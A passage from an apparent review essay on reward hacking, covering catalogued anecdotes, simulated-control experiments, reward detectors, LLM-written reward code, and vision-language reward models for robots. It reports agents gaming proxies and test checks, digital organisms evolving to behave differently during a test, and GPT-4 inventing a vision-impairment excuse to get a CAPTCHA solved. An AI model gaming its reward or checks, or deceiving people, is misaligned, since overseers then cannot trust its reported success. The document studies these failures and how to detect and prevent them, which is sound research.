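The counts depend on some judgement calls, such as whether hide-and-seek in a physics simulator is a game or a robotics case. The newest dated entry among the 51 is from 2021, which probably explains the lack of language model cases.

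Three of the 77 entries are about computer vision, and two of those are about CycleGAN. In the third, an evolutionary algorithm produced neural networks to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The examples alternated between the two kinds, and the networks exploited this order without learning any features of the mushrooms. No entry is about an image generator trained on human preferences or a vision-language model answering questions about a picture.

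In some of the robotics cases, vision is part of the reward. In one, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, and an image classifier estimated the probability that it had succeeded. The policy learned to move the arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a probability of 1.0 even though the task was not done. The classifier had not been trained on failures of this kind. The simulated claw exploited a similar weakness in a human viewer.

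Most of the robotics entries come from simulation, and only two of the 21 clearly involve a physical robot. One is a Lego vehicle that was rewarded for staying on a track, and learned to reverse along a straight section instead of following the path round a bend. The other is a Roomba vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. At least seven of the 21 exploit faulty physics in a simulator, which a physical robot cannot do.

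### How far the anecdotes can be trusted

Recorded cases show that a failure can happen, but not how common it is, because nobody collected the training runs that went as planned. We therefore can't use the 21 robotics entries and two vision entries to compare how often robots and vision systems hack their rewards.

How people collect these stories also affects which ones appear. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases where AI had "surprised its creators, especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and invited amusing contributions. The length of the DeepMind list depends partly on its publicity, since public attention brought in a number of new submissions, according to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an online post about the list.

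Arunkumar and colleagues found that training could also produce explanations padded with irrelevant reasons. These are less memorable than a burning boat going in circles and harder to recognise as failures, so I expect the catalogues to miss many such cases.

Records of reward hacking can't include failures that nobody noticed. Researchers training agents to play StarCraft saw the reward rising and thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent seemed to reach a character called the Oracle in 40% of attempts, far more often than earlier methods had. It was staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance, and when one looked like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success.

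The sources also vary in quality. The Roomba story comes from a tweet by the robot's owner. Dharna and colleagues explain that when OpenAI's GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and relayed the messages. The model did make up the excuse that it had a vision impairment, but press reports described it as hiring the person on its own initiative. The collection by Dharna and colleagues mostly leaves out staged tests of deception, and evaluators report incidents with released language models separately.

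Many of these failures no longer occur in the systems that produced them. For example, an agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for seeing new screens, and it stayed in the first town because the animated water and flowers kept changing the screen enough to count as new. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

### Ordinary bugs or a recurring problem

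The Pokémon fix supports the view that reward hacks are ordinary specification bugs: a developer writes the wrong requirement, the system meets it, and the developer corrects the requirement. Krakovna and colleagues partly agree, since they blame these behaviours on the specification and not on the learning algorithm. They call specification gaming "a good sign" for someone who is only testing whether an algorithm can maximise a score.

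Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem behind simulator bugs is a false assumption about the environment. Designers can make such assumptions about the real world too, even though it has no simulator bugs. For example, the designer of a system for directing traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable enough system could find one.

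Reward hacks can recur after researchers change the reward or the environment, which is the main objection to treating them as ordinary bugs. StarCraft agents left the battlefield when they had no reward for intermediate progress. When rewarded for damaging enemy units, they learned to let the units' shields regenerate so that they could damage the units again. In hide-and-seek, the hiders first won by grabbing a wall and running away forever. The researchers then enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders later learned to push ramps through the enclosing walls and out of the play area, where the seekers couldn't use them.

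In an older case from artificial life, a researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. He then randomised the test's inputs to prevent this. In response, the organisms evolved to perform only sometimes the tasks that sped up replication, so some still passed the test.

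Different people have also found the same hack with different algorithms, which is good evidence that the problem isn't specific to one algorithm or one careless designer. In 1994, an evolutionary algorithm that selected simulated creatures for speed produced tall ones that fell over. In 2018, a reinforcement learning agent that could redesign its own body gave itself very long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. In 1998, an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned reward for approaching a goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles, much as the boat did 18 years later.

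More capable systems may find loopholes that weaker ones miss. Earlier algorithms trained in the same NetHack environment without finding the yellow mould loophole. The researchers who reported it suspect that their agent explored more thoroughly because a language model had helped to define its reward.

A Minecraft example suggests that better initial training can also prevent a hack. The reward counted items that appeared in the player's inventory. An agent could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment. A policy first trained on a broad collection of human gameplay videos learned this hack, but a version that had specialised in the opening minutes of play, when people make basic tools, did not. The researchers think the specialised version already had a stronger tendency to craft items properly. This fits the reweighting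 rule, in which the result depends on the starting policy as well as the reward.

I think the ordinary-bug view is right about most individual cases but too optimistic about future ones. The repeated failures show that one correction may not be enough, but they come from the same selective catalogues as the other cases, which rarely include rewards that worked after a single correction. To find out how often corrections hold, researchers would have to change rewards deliberately and record every outcome, including the uninteresting ones.

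## Experiments in simulated control with hand-written rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulated tasks and trained policies of increasing capability on each. They reported the rewards that did no harm as well as those that did.

The tasks were to steer a few autonomous cars among human drivers, set the level of social distancing during an epidemic, give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. As with a robot arm, the policy in each task acts repeatedly, and its actions change the situations it faces next. The simulators compute both the proxy reward and the true reward, so the researchers could train policies on the proxy and measure the true reward exactly.

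Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the policy's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the task.

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
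| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No |
| Epidemic | Leaves out political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting, not points | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes, gradually |

Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, while measuring a different quantity from the intended one did harm in three of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference is plausible because a score with wrong weights still includes every intended quantity.

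The clearest failure involves cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Suppose 19 cars could drive at 30 metres per second if nobody merged, but everyone slows to 25 when a twentieth car joins. If the twentieth car stops on the slip road instead, the average speed is 28.5, but that car's passengers never arrive. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, and the true reward dropped sharply at the network size where the behaviour changed. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. A developer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would not have predicted the drop.

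The epidemic and insulin cases are more debatable. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier in the epidemic, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward also penalises the political damage of imposing rules before the public sees much illness. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so treatment cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised cost, and they also found reward hacking. Which policy counts as reward hacking in this task therefore depends on whether the designer cares more about health or cost.

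### Other kinds of capability

A proxy marked "no" in the table may still be unsafe. The Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement did no harm with larger networks, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Pan and colleagues also gave cars finer control over their acceleration and gave the epidemic policy better data through more testing. Both changes tended to lower the true reward, but neither clearly raised the proxy reward. This is weaker evidence that capable policies hack more, because hacking requires the policy to raise the proxy reward.

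In the other Riverraid task, larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. The proxy and true rewards therefore rose together. But some policies exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they collected reward for surviving without shooting.

### Trying to detect the failures

Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could identify bad policies without seeing the true reward. Each detector compared a policy's actions with what a smaller, trusted policy would do in the same situations. The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%.

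Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the epidemic task, averaging one measure of the difference over time scored 45.2%, while taking the range of another scored 88.1%. The range detector scored only 57.1% when the traffic proxy measured speed near the merge. You'd therefore need to know which detector suits the task before seeing the failure. The samples were also small. The epidemic test had six bad policies and seven acceptable ones, so ranking one more of the 42 pairs correctly adds 2.4 percentage points.

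*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested detection on a larger scale, using 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged that 21.3% contained reward hacking. The rate was 28.7% in Atari games and 16.2% in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used for walking robots. Among the algorithms, it ranged from 17.8% for SAC to 26.4% for A3C, which explores more aggressively.

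These percentages don't estimate how often robots or game-playing agents hack their rewards in general. The researchers built three of the environments specifically to provoke hacking. They also had to choose a true objective for each task, and for the walkers this included energy efficiency, so walking fast but wasting energy could count as hacking. The algorithms are also hard to compare. Standard SAC needs continuous actions, such as motor torques, so its low rate may partly reflect the environments that suit it.

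Shihab and colleagues wrote six detectors, one for each of these categories:

- meeting the literal specification but not its intent
- tampering with the reward
- optimising a poorly correlated proxy
- departing from normal behaviour
- exploiting bugs
- interfering with the policy's own reward signal, known as *wireheading*

The combined detectors had a precision of 78.4% (the share of flagged episodes that were hacks) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of hacks that were flagged). If those rates held across all the expert-labelled episodes, the detectors would catch about 375 hacks, miss about 84 and raise about 103 false alarms. The two detectors that contributed most compare the proxy with the true objective, so they couldn't work where nobody can measure the true objective, which is where developers most need help.

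For the other 13,091 episodes, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as a hack if at least three detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and treat the resulting overall rate, 23.7%, as exploratory. In their discussion, they also write that environments with discrete actions had 31.2% higher hacking rates than continuous control, but 31.2% is the Atari rate in the full set. The MuJoCo rate was 18.4%, so the difference is 12.8 percentage points.

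A separate experiment with 600 training runs varied the reward in three ways. Hacking was 31.2% lower with rewards closer to the true objective, 18.7% lower with rewards that gave frequent rather than occasional feedback, and 9.4% higher with more complex rewards. The first result nearly follows from the detection method, because the detectors flag gaps between the proxy and the true objective. The effect of frequent feedback is more informative, although all 600 runs used custom environments.

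### Limiting which situations a policy visits

A monitor acts after training has found a hack. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to prevent hacking by keeping the policy near behaviour for which the proxy works. Their guarantee depends on $r$, the correlation between the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ under the base policy:

$$r = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-\mathbb{E}[R]}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

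The averages and standard deviations $\sigma$ are computed over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes there. In the traffic task, human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so this failure hardly affects $r$.

Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be a new policy's gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations of the relevant reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

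$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the situations and actions of the two policies. With $r=0.6$ and $\chi^2=1$, the square root is 0.8. A proxy gain of 0.95 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, while a proxy gain of 0.8 or less guarantees no improvement. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations and actions the base policy sometimes produces.

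The usual KL penalty for language models compares the trained and base policies' action probabilities in each situation, but not how often each policy reaches that situation, so it can miss a gradual drift. An insulin controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If it gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, every decision is close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar can end up far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the situations visited detects the abnormal blood sugar directly.

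The researchers can't compute this divergence exactly, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The policy being trained loses reward where this network classifies its behaviour as unlike the base policy's. They test the method on a language model, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and three of Pan's tasks. The scores below are median true rewards over five runs with the best penalty of each kind, and higher is better.

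| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as on actions | Not tested |

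Without a penalty, policies trained on the proxy did worse than the base policy on every task, including the language one. In traffic, the penalty on situations achieved about 84% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. It achieved 86% in insulin but only 21% in the epidemic. The form of the penalty also mattered, since one version scored −2.18 in traffic, barely better than the base policy.

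For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are identical. It writes one answer to each prompt, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so only its actions can drift. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ when models hold long conversations or use tools. A robot, unlike a simple chatbot, can therefore reach a bad situation through many small, ordinary-looking steps.

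The language result is less certain. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, but the KL scores had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. The "true reward" was only a larger reward model, which the researchers didn't train on directly because they found that a policy could hack it too.

They also chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) raises this objection and also reports that the policies still visited situations the base policy never reached, because the second network had too little training to recognise them. More training greatly reduced these visits.

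That paper's own method assumes that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to the proxy, and trains the policy against the worst one. Its policies had better worst-case scores than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected, since the training maximised that score. A test on 1,000 randomly sampled reward functions for each level of correlation is better evidence. In the traffic and epidemic tasks, the method had higher average scores and less variation over a wide range of levels.

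### Reward code written by language models

People usually write rewards for robots by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said their own rewards were sub-optimal. Eureka gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one and scores the policies with a separate measure of success. GPT-4 then revises the best reward, using a summary of how the value of each part changed during training. Five rounds of this, repeated five times, produce 400 candidates per task.

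Eureka's rewards led to better policies than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The comparison used the same measure of success that the search had used to choose among candidate rewards, so it was not an independent test. If that measure leaves something out, choosing the best of 400 candidates can favour rewards that exploit the omission.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) write in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour reward code with no penalty for high torque. They therefore told GPT-4 to include safety terms, such as stability and smooth movement. They also used *domain randomisation*, which varies friction, motor strength and other physical properties during training so that the policy doesn't rely on one exact set of values.

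They then tested the policies on a real four-legged robot, which was supposed to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second:

| Reward | Domain randomisation | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---:|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka, with safety instruction | Ranges chosen by GPT-4 | 1.66 |
| Written by people | Ranges chosen by people | 1.32 |

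Neither policy in the first two rows had domain randomisation, so the reward probably explains why only one of them walked. But the two rewards came from separate searches and may have differed in more than the safety terms. Ma and colleagues also don't say how much of the original policy's failure came from overworked motors.

In DrEureka, when GPT-4 chose the ranges of physics to train on without guidance about which values the robot could handle, 15 of 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors. These policies had the same safety-conscious reward as the successful ones, so the dangerous movement came from the physics ranges rather than from reward hacking.

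### From the simulator to the robot

Exploits that rely on impossible physics, such as the walker that slid along with its legs overlapping, should fail on hardware. Domain randomisation should discourage exploits that need one precise friction value, but varying friction won't remove a collision bug present in every version of the simulator.

Some policies train inside a *learned world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. In principle, they can exploit its errors in the same way, by choosing actions for which it wrongly predicts a good result. These errors could be harder to find than a bug in a simulator's code. Testing the policy on a real robot would expose the false prediction, provided someone measures the result independently.

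Overworked motors are a different kind of problem, because a real robot can attempt the same movement. A simulator can calculate torque exactly, but this helps only if the designers include torque in the score, and the simulator won't show damage or a safety cut-off that nobody has modelled. Researchers also write the true rewards in simulated experiments, so those rewards include only what the researchers thought to measure. Pan and colleagues, for example, could measure the stranded car's delay to the second because they had already decided that commute time mattered.

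## Experiments on robots scored by models that watch video

Outside a simulator, a person or a program has to judge a robot's attempts from camera images. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) write that roboticists have usually labelled each attempt by hand or tuned a hand-written formula. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions formulas that count an object as placed when coloured pixels appear in the right part of the image. Labelling is slow, and colour-based formulas can fail when the lighting changes.

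A reward model that works from images avoids both problems. An early kind was the *success classifier*, a network that estimates from an observation whether the task is finished. Luo and colleagues cite a 2018 method that used one as a reward. The robot arm that moved oddly until an image classifier gave it a probability of 1.0 was exploiting this kind of reward. By 2023, researchers were using vision-language models for the same purpose. These models take the instruction in words, so one model can score many tasks.

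### From frames to a score

The probability of success that Robometer estimates at the last of its eight frames can serve as the reward for the whole attempt. RoboReward 8B, the larger of two models that Lee and colleagues trained, rates the video from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met).

The model in Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, gives a reward throughout the attempt. It takes the goal, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It then writes a short explanation of what has changed and outputs a progress figure $p_t$ between −100 and 100. The reward is

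$$r_t = \psi\,\mathrm{clip}(p_t, -c, c)$$

where $\psi$ sets the scale and the clip cuts off values beyond $\pm c$.

All of these models need to learn from examples of failure, but most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the end. Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points on the five-point scale. Schroeder and colleagues created failures by inserting random movements into simulated demonstrations and playing parts of real videos backwards.

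### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains against such a score. The instruction was "open the middle drawer", and the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

They used a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until they form a short sequence of arm movements. It had first learned from demonstrations. The researchers then trained its 251.7 million movement-generating parameters with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. At the start it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. After training, they tested every policy on the same 512 simulated starting conditions:

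| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its developers' training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The completion signal measures how far the requested drawer is open. The runs rewarded with it had the same starting policy, training algorithm and number of attempts as the Robometer runs, so the difference comes from the reward. When three more runs per reward on a second machine are included, every Robometer run raised wrong-object failures by at least 7.4 points, and no completion run raised them by more than 4.1.

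Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how harmful wrong-object failures are. If one is as bad as a success is good, training on Robometer made the robot slightly worse (10.2 - 10.9 = -0.7 points), while training on completion improved it by 12.3 points.

The new wrong-object failures mostly replaced attempts that had achieved nothing. Luo and colleagues found this in a second study, which started with a policy already partly trained on learned rewards. Over five runs, they compared each attempt with the original policy's attempt from the same starting condition. Training turned 302 plain failures into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

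The developers' recipe in the table penalizes the policy for every time step and ends the attempt once Robometer's probability of success passes 0.6. This could have helped by giving more frequent feedback. But when Luo and colleagues applied the 0.6 threshold to 4,464 stored drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed it, compared with 73% of successes. Wrong-object failures also passed about 60 steps sooner on average, so their time penalty was smaller.

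Limiting how far the policy moves would not have separated the good runs from the bad ones, because policies trained on Robometer and on completion ended at nearly the same KL divergence from the starting policy (2.46 and 2.33 per decision). Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem either, because successes and wrong-object failures had both risen at every checkpoint in the second study, and a shorter run gave fewer of both.

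Luo and colleagues also produced ordinary overoptimisation with the same reward model. They froze the policy and trained only a selector, which picked one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to start from. In one GRPO run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Anyone tracking the success rate would have noticed the drop. Wrong-object failures clearly rose in 11 of the 29 settings they tried with the selector.

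### The same failure on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulator-trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm in front of a matching cabinet, with no further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials and succeeded in 10.8%. After training on Robometer, it opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials and succeeded in 17.5%. After training on completion, it opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% and succeeded in 20.0%.

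The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain. Its direction is more certain, because each of the three Robometer policies had more wrong-object failures than any of the completion policies.

This experiment shows that the learned behaviour carries over to hardware, but no policy was trained on real images. The researchers did use Robometer to score videos of the starting policy's physical trials. The average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. Training on real video would probably produce the same failure, and perhaps a worse one, because opening the wrong drawer scored higher than opening the right one.

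### How an accurate reward model missed it

Robometer's 85% accuracy at scoring successes above failures is its *AUROC*, which Luo and colleagues calculated on 512 simulated attempts by the starting policy.

There were 88 successes and 424 failures. Of the failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were plain ones. A randomly chosen failure is therefore a wrong-object failure 17% of the time, and the overall figure is a weighted average of two separate comparisons:

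$$0.850 \approx \frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914$$

Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 for separating successes from wrong-object failures and 0.914 for separating them from plain failures. Wrong-object failures have little effect on the overall AUROC. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored all of them above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored all of them below every success.

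Training depends on the average scores, which were 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Under the reweighting rule, wrong-object failures and successes should both become more common, and they did.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether Robometer takes account of which drawer the instruction names. They rescored 3,584 stored attempts with different instructions and left the frames unchanged:

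| Instruction given to Robometer | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Attempts that opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer clearly distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle one scored higher than before. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake, although its training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. Those pairs may have trained it to detect a different action or object better than a different position among identical objects. Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

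### Predicting the failure before training

If the rule is right, it should also predict when wrong-object failures will *not* increase. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube nearby was either blue or a slightly different red.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the cubes, it usually went to the same place and stacked whichever cube was now there. More training could therefore shift it from one position to the other, so that it stacked the decoy more often and the target less often, or the reverse. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube was there.

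They fixed a prediction for each of three arrangements, then trained three policies on Robometer in each:

| Position of target, and decoy colours | Average score, target stack | Average score, decoy stack | Predicted change in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| First; near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second; near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
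| First; near-red and blue | 0.67 | 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

The third arrangement is the same as the first, except that the policy also trained on a blue decoy. Robometer gave blue stacks in the second position an average score of 0.17. The policy made one choice of position for both colours, so the low blue scores pushed it towards the first position, where the target was. Task success reached 88% in the second arrangement and 84% in the third. In the first, training on true success eliminated decoy stacks, so the policy was able to learn the task.

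This is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, but the prediction required the researchers to judge which kinds of attempt compete with each other. In all three arrangements, decoy stacks scored above the average of all attempts, which was between 0.30 and 0.34. If the researchers had compared decoy stacks with that average, as they did for the drawers, they would have predicted an increase in all three arrangements and been wrong about two. They avoided this mistake by first studying how the starting policy chose its cube.

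Developers can use the same comparison to check a new reward. This takes 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and on a physical robot a person can label the videos. The prediction was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues retrained the whole movement generator, and they made seven of those predictions before training. However, those studies cover only two tasks, and the check works only for a kind of failure that someone has thought to label.

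### Repairing the reward by re-rendering

In a wrong-object failure, the robot earns its score by moving something the instruction does not name. Luo and colleagues removed that source of reward without changing Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they used the stored simulator states to render the eight frames again with every unnamed object in its starting position. Robometer then scored the new frames. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction did not name, the new frames showed the arm moving while the drawer stayed in its starting position.

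On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. Successes still averaged 0.61. With three policies trained on the re-rendered reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, much like the results for policies trained on the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

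Two further tests show why putting the objects back matters. In the first, the researchers re-rendered the frames without moving anything, and wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. In the second, they gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so nearly every success received zero reward under this rule. After training with the rule, the policy succeeded in 25 of 512 attempts, down from 88.

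The main limit of re-rendering is that it needs a simulator that stores the position of every object. In the drawer task, a simulator that can put the other drawers back can also measure the requested one, and rewarding that measurement worked just as well. Re-rendering would be more useful for a task such as folding a shirt neatly, where the simulator can identify the relevant object but success is hard to write as a formula. It can't change what a real camera saw, so it helps a physical robot only if the robot is trained in simulation. It also doesn't correct other scoring errors, such as a high score for handling the right object badly.

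### When reward rises without any success

In the drawer experiment, the reward model helped the robot learn its task. Gumbsch and colleagues report a simpler and more complete failure. A simulated robot had to fit a nut onto a peg, and a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, classified each video as a success or failure. It often classified the attempt as a success while the robot was still picking up the nut. Over five runs, the policy earned more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. In this case, a check on true success would have exposed the problem immediately.

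Besides reward hacking, a policy can fail because the reward is too flat or noisy to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish the two problems by comparing *perceived success*, the highest progress the reward model assigns, with the trained policy's true success. High perceived success with low true success means reward hacking. If both are low, they call the failure *signal-limited*, meaning that the reward model correctly scores the task as unfinished but gives the policy too little guidance.

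The experiments used 40 tasks in four simulation suites and on a real robot. Each policy began with random movements and had no demonstrations to copy. Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the reward, on 7 with GPT-5 and on 5 with Gemini. Policies trained with the specialised reward models Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND passed 40% success on four tasks in one simulation suite and had almost no success elsewhere.

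Failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were mostly reward hacking, while failures with SOLE-R1 were more often signal-limited. Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by main cause. For GPT-5, 42% came from wrongly detecting success, for example by mistaking a gripper near an object for one holding it. The figure was 38% for Gemini 3 Pro and 9% for SOLE-R1. The most common cause for SOLE-R1, at 34%, was missing a brief event such as a first contact or a latch coming loose.

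Schroeder and colleagues built SOLE-R1, chose the tasks and sorted the failures themselves, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison. Their tests on altered versions of SOLE-R1 are more informative, because these compare versions of the same model. When they removed the simulated failures from its training, leaving only successes and partly reversed videos, reward hacking increased substantially. When they removed the written reasoning, failures shifted towards weak signals instead.

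Robometer did poorly here but raised success by 10 points in the drawer experiment. The two results are compatible because the drawer policy already opened the right drawer in about one attempt in six, which gave training some successes to reinforce, while a policy that moves at random has almost none. The comparison of perceived and true success could also miss a case like the drawers, because it averages over all attempts at a task. A policy that opened the right drawer half the time and the wrong one the other half would have fairly high perceived and true success.

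### How far the scores are wrong

Lee and colleagues measured scoring errors directly. Their benchmark has 2,831 videos of 14 kinds of robot, each with a human-checked progress score from 1 to 5. They tested 22 models and reported the average distance between predicted and correct scores. One part of the benchmark, RoboArena, contains failures that occurred naturally when researchers tested robot policies.

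| Reward model | Average error, whole benchmark | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The averages don't show how much the error varied between settings. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of videos and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B came first overall but was off by 1.39 points on a two-armed robot.

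Lee and colleagues argue that reward models with lower error lead to better policies. In three simulated tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the trained policy was 0.83. They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer, and tested each policy 20 times. The success rates on the two tasks were 75% and 90% when a person gave the rewards, 50% and 80% with RoboReward 8B, and 10% and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

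This supports using average error to reject poor reward models, but average error is a weaker test for reward hacking. Scoring a failure 3 instead of 1 adds the same error as scoring a success 3 instead of 5, but the first mistake rewards the policy for failing, while the second reduces its reward for succeeding. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error of the 22 models, yet in the drawer experiment it gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

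### When the wording changes the score

The score can also depend on how someone phrases the instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took 2,390 videos from the benchmark by Lee and colleagues and wrote 21,673 paraphrases of the videos' instructions. Three language models checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. In one example, a reward model gave the same video a score of 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

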